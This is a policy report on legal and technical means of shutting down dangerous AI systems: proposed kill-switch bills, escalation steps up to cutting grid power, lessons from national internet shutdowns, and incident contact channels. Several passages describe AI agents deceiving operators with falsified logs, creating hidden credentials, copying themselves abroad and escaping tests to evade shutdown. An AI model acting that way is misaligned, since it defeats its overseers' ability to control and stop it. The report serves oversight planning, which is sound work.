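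*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) summarizes recommendations that would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Pairing the shutdown power with verified protocols is sensible, because an order to a company that has never tested its shutdown procedure might achieve little. But the summary does not define an emergency, and the legislature would have to pass a law before anyone could issue an order. Bureau of AI reported that the governor-elect intended to work with legislators on this from January.

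The federal SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts to comment on the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. The bill would also give the government "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The emergency authority would reduce the decision delay only if the bill specified what evidence shows such a danger, who decides, and how soon a company can appeal.

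Two earlier federal proposals specify more. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu co-sponsored in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model in certain emergencies. The secretary would first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes a graduated response that starts with slowing the model down. Consulting two other offices could delay the decision by hours unless they had agreed beforehand on how to reply at night. The graduated steps might offset this delay, since officials may be more willing to order a slowdown than a complete stop.

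The Act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing power. Companies that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to refuse. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and its managers might decide to pay it while they contested the order.

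The FRONTIER Act has the clearest provisions for appeals. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the government would have to justify its order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. The emergency power would apply to catastrophic risks, which include risks of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe only under this Act. That would end arguments about which agency is in charge, but officials would have no other emergency power to use if an incident fell just outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

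The proposals conflict over the role of the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk, which could block California's plan. Bureau of AI describes an updated version as setting a minimum for state laws instead. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If a final law left the division of powers unclear, a company could spend the first day of an emergency disputing California's right to give it orders.

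### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

A minister or governor who orders a shutdown still depends on other people to carry it out. In their October 2026 Brown University paper, Colgan and colleagues rank the available actions in a table, from the most precise and least costly to the bluntest.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
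| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a disconnection from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges, data-centre operator | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
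| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Grid power becomes relevant only if the earlier steps fail. They could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because people cannot quickly agree that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues stress that these failures are not independent. A capable system could cause them by deceiving or pressuring the people who would stop it, or by sending them false data. Planners therefore cannot multiply the small probabilities of each failure and conclude that a combined failure is too unlikely to matter.

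The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented data centre capacity. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm falsified logs and creates new credentials under the firm's account. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

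The AI Kill Switch Act might not help in this case, because the mid-sized firm would probably fall below the revenue threshold and the developer could not stop the agent even if ordered to. The Act's duty to maintain shutdown capabilities might solve this if it required developers to keep a means of control over the models they license, but that would change licensing contracts substantially. NC12 suits the case better, at least in Britain, because it would place duties on the data centre whatever the size of the firm renting space there.

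Under current US law, the government would realistically need a court order to force an AI shutdown. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Heatmap News, 2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because activity on its computers threatens people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, it would grow 64-fold during a three-day wait. Colgan and colleagues therefore conclude that officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

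Their case for studying grid power concerns moderately severe emergencies. Officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, but if they were dealing with a moderately dangerous agent at a known address, they would be more likely to follow the law and lose days doing so.

### Whether a last resort is worth having

Supporters of these powers want governments to be able to act when a company does not. According to Computer Weekly, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, said on X that the UK is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil. Lieu argues that powerful systems may resist human intervention.

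The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence for or against a government shutdown power. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own tests once they understood what had happened, so a government order would not have ended them sooner. OpenAI's decision to continue on 27 June comes closest to supporting such a power, but officials would have had to know about the alert and interpret it better than OpenAI's staff did.

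Companies can also act faster than ministers. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If these worked, the system would be off before anyone reached the Secretary of State. A government order would still matter if the company refused to shut the system down, had no such procedure, or had lost control of the system.

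| Route | Last reported status | Decision delay | Execution delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 | MPs' proposal; the government rejected the idea in September 2026 | Shorter: a minister decides without going to court first | Shorter at British data centres that have the equipment and have practised |
| UK government amendment | Tabled in October 2026 | Little direct effect; testing and inspection may help officials recognise a danger | No direct effect |
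| California's recommendations | Not law in November 2026 | Shorter if the legislature defines an emergency | Shorter if the verified protocols work |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Depends on the definition of a serious and immediate danger | Depends on what developers must prepare |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, July 2026 | Shorter than going to court, though consultation takes time | Shorter for large developers that control the machines |
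| FRONTIER Act | Proposal, July 2026 | Shorter if officials can readily show a catastrophic risk | Depends on the developer's control of the model |
| Cutting grid power | Existing US law, not written for this purpose | Long, because it probably requires a court order | Long if backup power lasts |

Backup power is a much bigger problem for the measure in the last row than for the others. A cooperating operator can switch off the servers whatever their source of electricity, so ordering the data centre to act has an advantage over ordering the utility.

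Copies of an AI model running abroad are a problem for every design of shutdown power. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so copies could run at more and smaller sites, which are harder to find. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown order is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue the order. Stopping the copies within a government's reach could still slow the spread, but officials would need help from other countries to contain the incident.

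Harm to bystanders may be the hardest objection to meet. A data centre can host many customers, and shutting down the whole site to stop one agent could interrupt a hospital's records or a utility's control systems. NC12 counts large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophic risk, so a badly targeted order could cause the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. NC12 lets a minister limit an order to the AI systems, but does not require the minister to try that first. An operator could make the narrower order practical by recording in advance which machines serve which customers and testing whether staff can isolate one customer without disconnecting the rest.

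Some opponents think the switch itself is the greater danger, as the title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) indicates. For example, an attacker or an AI system could take control of the channel for shutdown orders and switch off services across the country. NC12's secure channels would reduce that risk but would also give attackers a valuable target. Operators could require a second person to confirm each order through a separate channel, which might add several minutes to the decision delay, a short time compared with waiting for a court. Confirmation would not stop a genuine order given for a bad reason, and governments with the power to switch off communications networks have often abused it.

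## Government power to shut down communications networks

If nobody can identify the machines an AI agent is using, a government might try to shut down the network that connects them. No government has publicly reported doing this, but many have cut communications during protests, wars and school exams. Those shutdowns give some idea of how fast such an order takes effect and how often officials misuse the power.

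### How an order takes effect

Governments usually shut down networks by ordering phone and internet companies to do it, typically under a law or licence that obliges the companies to obey. When Egypt cut communications in January 2011, Egyptian law required all three mobile operators to comply, according to a Vodafone statement quoted by Naharnet.

Mobile operators can turn off data, text messages or calls in one district or a whole country. An internet provider can withdraw its *routes*, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach its customers, or it can leave the routes in place and filter the traffic, dropping everything except what it chooses to let through. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* that outsiders can easily see when routes have gone, but have to probe the network or measure its traffic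 to detect filtering.

Egypt cut off internet access in January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, mainly by withdrawing routes. At 20:00 GMT on 27 January, 2,928 blocks of Egyptian internet addresses were reachable. The main disconnection began at 22:12, and about 2,500 blocks became unreachable within 20 minutes. By 23:30 only 176 were still reachable. Scientific American reported that five large providers had shut down one after another, about three minutes apart. Narelle Clark of the Internet Society of Australia suggested in iTnews' *Egypt's net ruled by phone, not kill switch* that officials had phoned each company in turn.

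The 20 minutes do not include the whole delay in carrying out the order, because the exact time of the order is unknown. *Isolation.. The cutting of communication during the January 2011 revolution* (Ramadan, 2018) reports that the interior minister, Habib Al-Adly, gave instructions more than once on 27 January to cut the internet that evening.

Egypt had prepared for its nationwide communications cut in January 2011. A 2003 law let the authorities take control of networks in situations related to national security. In 2008 the government set up an "emergency room", where ministries, the telecoms regulator and the operators met in a crisis. They cut communications during a strike that April and ran a more elaborate trial in October 2010, which exposed gaps in their method for slowing down websites. Ministers met on 20 January 2011, a week before the nationwide cut, to plan for the protests.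 Egypt used its standing authority, standing contacts and live drills against its own citizens, and experts recommend the same preparations for AI incidents.

Iran relied on filtering when it shut down the internet during mass protests on 8 January 2026. At 11:42 UTC its main state carrier began withdrawing routes for IPv6, a newer type of internet address that accounts for little of the country's traffic. Overall traffic began to collapse at 16:30. It was down by nearly 90% at 17:00 and effectively zero by about 18:45, according to Belson's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026). The visible shutdown took about two and a quarter hours. Nobody outside the government knows when the order came, but the loss of the IPv6 routes suggests that engineers had started work almost five hours before the main cut.

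*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) shows that about 98% of the country's routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address, stayed in place during the shutdown. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) explains that this let the authorities restore access for chosen users while blocking everyone else. They may have planned this better than they carried it out. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (IODA, 2026) cites another monitoring group's view that the shutdown was rushed, because it also disabled Iran's domestic network and the SIM cards of privileged users.

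Such exceptions weaken a shutdown. Egypt left one provider, Noor, connected until 31 January because the stock exchange used it. Activists used a Noor connection in a Cairo apartment to send news abroad. An AI agent trying to get past a shutdown could use such a connection too.

Dainotti and colleagues also observed infected computers during the Egyptian cut. On 31 January a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers that take instructions from a controller, began scanning the internet from thousands of machines around the world. Its Egyptian machines apparently could not receive their instructions, but they joined in soon after Egypt reconnected. A worm that needed no controller kept scanning throughout, wherever outgoing connections still worked. A network cut might likewise pause an AI agent that depends on a model running elsewhere, but not one with its own copy of the model.

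### Standing powers in the United States, Britain and India

Section 706 of the US Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities without asking Congress first. The president can close radio facilities, including mobile networks, after proclaiming a national emergency (U.S. Department of Justice, 1941). Closing wire facilities, a power Congress added in 1942, requires a proclamation that "there exists a state or threat of war" (U.S. Code).

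JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticises these powers as sweeping. They are also poorly suited to an AI incident. An agent that escapes from a company's tests is not obviously a threat of war, so the president might be able to close mobile networks but not the cables connecting data centres. The law's wording predates the internet, and no court has ruled on whether it lets a president shut down internet providers. A company could therefore challenge a shutdown order when officials needed it to comply.

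A separate US procedure, SOP 303, covers local mobile shutdowns. Officials drew it up after the London bombings of July 2005, partly to stop anyone detonating a bomb by phone. State security officials or the Department of Homeland Security decide on a shutdown, and a federal coordination centre asks them a fixed series of questions to check that it is necessary. The centre then notifies the mobile companies, whose participation is voluntary.

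Most of the text is secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested it, including the list of questions, in July 2012. The department refused, arguing that criminals who knew the procedure could impersonate officials and get around the checks, according to Midpage's summary of the case. A district judge sided with EPIC in 2013. In February 2015 an appeals court reversed that decision and held that the department could withhold "much, if not all" of the document, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. The appeals court sent the case back to determine whether any parts could be released separately.

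The department's worry is reasonable, but the secrecy prevents the public from judging whether the questions are strict enough or how long they take to answer. A government could publish what evidence it requires while keeping the passwords and call-back numbers secret.

In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 allows the Secretary of State to order the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety, public health or national security. The provider can object only afterwards. Ministers can also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lapse seven days after they are put before Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

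British police have restricted a mobile network at least once. After the bombings of 7 July 2005, the City of London Police had the operator O2 reserve its network around Aldgate station for emergency responders for several hours. The London Assembly later found that the group coordinating the emergency response had decided against doing this anywhere in London. The police force had a working contact at O2, which acted on the force's request without knowing about that decision.

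India has the most detailed rules of the three. Under regulations from 2017, a shutdown needed an order from the home secretary of the central government or of a state. If this was impossible, another authorised senior official could give the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. A committee of officials had to review every order within five working days. The rules originally set no maximum duration.

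That omission mattered in Jammu and Kashmir, where the government cut communications in August 2019 before ending the region's autonomy. A newspaper editor challenged the cut, and in January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely, that suspensions had to be necessary and proportionate, and that officials had to publish their orders so that people could contest them. The court did not restore service, but left the government to review its own orders. Fast mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021.

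In late 2020, the government limited each order to 15 days. New rules in November 2024 kept that limit and the 24-hour confirmation requirement, and wrote the duty to publish into the regulations.

### How governments use these powers

The campaign group Access Now counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Its report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* by Rosson and Anthonio (2026), lists 95 in Myanmar and 65 in India, together just over half the total, as well as 20 in Pakistan, 19 in Russia and 11 in Iran. The total includes blocks on individual platforms and some shutdowns imposed by armed groups or foreign governments.

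| Context | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns, and the table leaves out smaller categories. Access Now classified the shutdowns itself because governments often give no reason for them. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they did, they cited national security or public safety, although most of the protests were against the government or organised by opposition parties.

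The number of shutdowns depends heavily on how they are counted. Access Now treats an entire exam period as one shutdown, so the six exam shutdowns it counted in Iraq covered 36 nationwide interruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* recorded only 916 shutdowns over seven years. Nearly half were in India, and 70.8% of the total lasted a day or less.

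Recent orders in Delhi were short and local, but they still cut off people who wanted to protest. Bilkul Online's *Home Ministry orders suspension of mobile internet services near Jantar Mantar* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the ministry suspended mobile internet for eight hours near Jantar Mantar, a protest site where students had been demonstrating over irregularities in national exams. In October, Punjabi Jagran's *ਦਿੱਲੀ 'ਚ 24 ਘੰਟਿਆਂ ਲਈ ਇੰਟਰਨੈੱਟ ਬੰਦ!* (2026) described a 24-hour suspension within four kilometres of central Delhi's main ceremonial avenue, ordered the day before another planned protest.

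Democracies with few shutdowns can also misuse the power. On 11 August 2011, BART, the San Francisco area's public rail operator, switched off mobile service in several underground stations for about three hours. It had heard that protesters planned to use phones to coordinate a demonstration over a fatal shooting by BART police. BART said crowded platforms would be dangerous. It owned the underground equipment, so it didn't need SOP 303 or a mobile company's consent, and nobody outside BART could question the decision.

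Even a brief cut can do considerable harm. The OECD estimated that Egypt's five days without internet cost about $90 million, or $18 million a day, not counting longer-term damage. Ramadan also describes a woman who had a stroke on the night of the cut. The hospital needed an ultrasound machine, but the employee who had the part to switch it on had gone home, and nobody could phone him. She died the next day, though the cut was probably not the only cause, because staff had also been slow to treat her. In another case, friends of an 18-year-old who had been shot could not call an ambulance, and he bled for an hour and a half before they got him to a hospital.

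### Whether shutdowns reduce violence

Governments have legitimate security reasons for cutting communications. Insurgents in Iraq detonated bombs by phone, and a drone steered over a mobile network can lose its link when the network goes down. False rumours can also get people killed. In India in 2018, mobs murdered more than 20 people after WhatsApp messages warned of child kidnappers. Officials who expect a riot that evening may see a few hours without mobile internet as the lesser harm.

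The case for a shutdown is strongest when the threat depends on the network and officials know where the threat is. It would not have applied to the Madrid train bombings of 2004, in which the bombers used phone alarm clocks as timers, or to the London bombings, in which they set off the bombs by hand. Cutting off a district to stop rumours also prevents the police from correcting them and residents from calling for help online.

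Iran's shutdown in June 2025, during its war with Israel, had the stated reason most like a response to an AI incident. The government said it was deterring Israeli cyberattacks. Aceto and colleagues report that filtering reduced Iran's international traffic by about 90%. The filtering may well have blocked some attacks, but no public measure shows how many, and it also kept people from getting information from abroad.

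Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) tested the claim that shutdowns calm unrest by comparing daily records of protests across Indian states with the timing and location of shutdowns. Violent protest tended to increase as a shutdown continued, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak's explanation is that peaceful demonstrations need more coordination than riots, so people who cannot coordinate turn to less orderly tactics.

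Officials cut the internet where they already expect trouble, so a shutdown may not have caused the violence that follows it. Comparing the course of a protest over several days reduces this problem, but it cannot rule out that officials correctly predicted the violence. The study is therefore stronger evidence that shutdowns do not reliably calm unrest than that they cause violence.

In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo spread to more places after Egypt's communications cut on 28 January 2011, which he attributed partly to people going outside to find out what was happening. The effect of the cut is hard to isolate because it was a single event and the police also withdrew from the streets that day. Dainotti and colleagues similarly conclude that the shutdown did not quell the protests and may have brought more people out.

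*Pulling the Plug* (2015), by Anita Gohdes, compared nationwide network outages in Syria with daily records of people killed by government forces. Government forces killed more people around the outages, which suggests that the government used the shutdowns to support military operations. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar, an aid worker told reporters that people take shelter as soon as their phones lose signal, because an airstrike usually follows.

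These studies give little reason to expect that cutting off a whole city or country will prevent violence. None of them covers a brief cut aimed at a specific bomb or drone, or shows how a shutdown would affect an AI agent, which has no grievance and cannot protest in the streets.

### Which safeguards restrain abuse

Legislators can try to limit shutdown powers in several ways, most of which would cause little delay in an emergency. Nobody has measured these delays directly, so the table gives estimates.

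| Safeguard | Delay before the cut | What has happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Minutes, if officials agree on the evidence beforehand | Egypt's law allowed cuts in any situation related to national security |
| Expiry date | None | Governments can issue a new order when the old one runs out |
| Publication | Minutes, or none if it follows the cut | India publishes orders but remains a frequent user |
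| Approval by a judge | About an hour with a judge on call; days without | Few countries require it |
| Court review afterwards | None | Rulings have often come years later |

Narrow legal conditions for a shutdown prevent abuse only if someone outside the government can enforce them. Indian law allows suspensions for a public emergency or public safety, and officials have used that wording to justify shutdowns during protests. A condition based on an observable fact, such as the presence of a particular device at a known location, would be harder to interpret broadly, but like any precise condition, it might not cover a new kind of attack.

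An expiry date ends a shutdown that officials have forgotten about, but it does not stop a government that wants to continue, as the repeated orders in Kashmir showed. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common each year, and Access Now counted 75 that continued from 2025 into 2026. Iran's second shutdown of 2026 lasted 87 days before a partial restoration on 26 May, according to Cloudflare (2026).

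A time limit reduces the harm from each shutdown, but it may also tempt governments to order more of them. Madory argues that nightly "internet curfews", which Iran used in 2022, make shutdowns less damaging to the authorities and therefore easier to choose. The same applies to the eight-hour orders in Delhi.

Publishing a shutdown order gives people something to challenge in court, and publication may have had some effect in India. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reports that shutdowns there have declined, though India still ranks second in the world. The decline could have other causes, such as fewer episodes of unrest. Publication helps less where courts are weak or where the shutdown ends before anyone can file a case.

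Courts sometimes rule quickly on shutdowns. In January 2019, Zimbabwe's High Court ordered the government to restore internet access about a week after it was first cut, because the minister who ordered the shutdown had no power to do so. Egypt's courts took much longer. In May 2011, a court fined Mubarak, who had left office, and two of his ministers 540 million Egyptian pounds. The Benton Institute's *Egypt* (2011) reports that the court also faulted the mobile companies for complying without a proper warrant. In 2018 a higher court cancelled the fine, ruling that the shutdown had protected national security.

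Even a clear defeat in court may not deter a government from restricting internet access again. In 2020, the court of the West African regional bloc ruled that Togo's 2017 internet shutdown was unlawful. During protests in 2025, Togo slowed internet access every day from 9 a.m. to midnight for more than two months.

Reviewing a shutdown afterward is therefore a weak substitute for requiring approval beforehand. If most shutdowns last no more than a day, a committee that has five working days to meet will usually meet after the shutdown has ended. India's committees also consist of government officials, who have little reason to embarrass their colleagues.

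Prior approval from a judge need not take long. If the number of agents doubled every 12 hours, it would grow by about 6% during a one-hour wait for an on-call judge and by 41% during a six-hour wait. A one-hour delay would seldom decide the outcome at that rate, but it could if the number doubled every 20 minutes, because it would then grow eightfold in that hour.

In 2013, after the BART case, California passed a law that normally requires public authorities to get a judge's order before they interrupt communications. If there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury and no time to get an order, they can act first but must normally apply to a court within six hours. The government can therefore act quickly, and a judge sees the case while the shutdown may still be in progress. Britain's proposed NC12 is looser, because it gives the minister seven days to report to Parliament and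 provides for court challenges only to enforcement steps.

The California rule would not have protected the BART protest, because three hours without phone service was enough to disrupt it. A brief cut can achieve its purpose before any court hears about it, so the law also has to limit what officials can cut. For AI incidents, legislators could restrict the power to servers in data centres and exclude phone and home internet connections. That would make the power less useful against a demonstration, though officials could still take a messaging service offline by shutting down its servers. The order would need to name the machines and explain how they are connected to the AI agent, which responders should know anyway before they disconnect anything.

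## Standing contacts between governments, cloud companies and AI developers

Even a shutdown order that names the right machines has to reach the people who run them, and so does a warning. In July 2026, Anthropic was still trying to reach one affected organisation six days after identifying the intrusion. A standing contact shortens such delays because the introductions have already been made.

### What a contact needs in order to save time

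Suppose that at 2 a.m. an engineer at an AI developer discovers a test agent running on a cloud company's machine. The engineer needs someone at the cloud company to answer. A mailbox that staff read only in office hours can delay the response by a whole weekend. The person on duty also needs permission to act, or the engineer will still have to wait for approval from the cloud company's chain of command.

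The cloud company then must verify the caller, because a criminal could pose as a developer to get a competitor disconnected or to obtain a customer's data. If the two companies have already exchanged phone numbers, the desk can call back within minutes. Email is a poor substitute when an agent may have got into the developer's accounts.

Both sides should agree beforehand on what evidence is enough to act on. For a rented machine, this would normally include its internet address, the time and time zone of the activity, and a log extract. The time matters because cloud companies reassign addresses, sometimes within minutes, so a report with a time that is off by an hour could lead staff to disconnect an innocent customer.

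Logs may also contain personal data or trade secrets, so lawyers on each side may want to read them first. A contract or law that already permits the exchange removes that step. A request form that both sides know prevents misunderstandings about what the caller wants, for example that the disk be copied before the machine is disconnected. The form can also state who else may see the information. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol for this, a set of labels ranging from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

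The cloud company can still refuse, which would send the developer to a court or a government.

### The channels in use

No single desk covers AI incidents. Developers have several partial channels, most of which governments and companies built for other purposes.

| Channel | What it can do | Main gap in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber centres, such as CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Warn many organisations and help find an unfamiliar victim's security staff | They usually rely on companies to disconnect machines |
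| AI security institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States | Assess what a model can do, often through existing agreements with its developer | Governments set them up mainly to test models and do research |
| Frontier Model Forum | Let large developers warn each other | Most potential victims are not members |
| Cloud companies' abuse desks | Disconnect the customer or machine | An urgent report may wait among reports of spam and fraud |
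| Cybercrime contacts between governments | Ask another country to preserve evidence at any hour | An accident may not count as a crime |
| US–China incident channel | Carry warnings between the two governments | Neither government has published a threshold or named a desk |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could help one developer warn another about a method for defeating safeguards, but it would not have helped OpenAI reach Hugging Face, which is not a member. For companies without a prior relationship, a simple aid is *security.txt*, a standard website file that lists whom to contact about a security problem. The owner has to keep it up to date.

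The Budapest Convention on cybercrime comes closest to a staffed desk between governments. Each member country must name a contact who is available around the clock, and other members can ask that contact to preserve computer data quickly while their slower request for disclosure goes through. Governments could use the same arrangement for AI incidents, but it would need to cover cases in which nobody intended a crime.

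The US government is also building closer relations with developers. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The promises are voluntary and add dates to an accord the companies signed on 29 September, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes. The new teams would suit a duty desk, but none of the dated promises requires one.

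On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the US and China agreed less than a week later to set up a communication channel for such incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) treats as a separate matter.

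The White House wrote of "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council of "AI incidents" in the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference mostly reflects President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", but an official on duty would need to know that both terms cover the same event. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

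A week after that speech, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what the recipient of a warning should do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive and warns that distrust could hinder even those exchanges.

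A working telephone line also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Technical staff who already speak every month might be easier to reach than a minister, because taking the call would carry less political meaning.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

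Laws can create a contact by requiring a company to report to a particular office by a deadline. Under California's law, for example, most reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadlines below are for a first report.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California, in force | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
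| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

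The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code gives developers more time to report a death than a breach, perhaps because the drafters expected that establishing that a model contributed to a death would take longer than establishing that it had left its developer's servers.

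These deadlines do little to help detect incidents, because the period starts only when the developer finds out. In California, it starts when the incident is discovered, and under the EU code, it starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, so even a one-hour deadline would not have produced a report before then.

The definitions matter as much as the number of hours. California's category for loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems are not known to have injured anyone, so the incident would have fallen outside that category, though it might have fit another. This is a good reason for the state to widen the definition, which its officials have considered doing.

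All of these deadlines are too long for containment, so a developer should call the cloud company without waiting to finish its legal report. Regulators mainly need the report to learn what happened and to warn others, and a rushed report is often wrong.

### The US information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, though it is separate from the agency CISA) has given American companies some legal protection for such calls. It protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. An indicator could be an attacking machine's address or a sample of malicious code.

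The law expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it in temporary funding bills, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The protections were therefore in force in early December but due to expire within days.

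Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to attach the extension to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. He wants the renewal to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

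It is unclear whether the lapses slowed anyone down. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. The alliance's members already trust each other and have lawyers who know the process, so a lapse would be least noticeable there. AI developers and small hosting companies have more reason to worry, because many are still setting up their contacts.

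The law's wording may also not cover everything companies need to share about AI. Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of it, but would like Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. The law is harder to apply to an agent that gets out of a test by accident. The agent's address and stolen passwords look like ordinary indicators, but a description of how the model reasons might not, and lawyers could spend the first morning of an incident deciding whether it qualifies.

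Companies can also report voluntarily through the JCDC, CISA's partnership with industry. The JCDC's AI playbook explains what CISA may do with the information it receives, so companies don't have to ask.

### A private warning about cryptography

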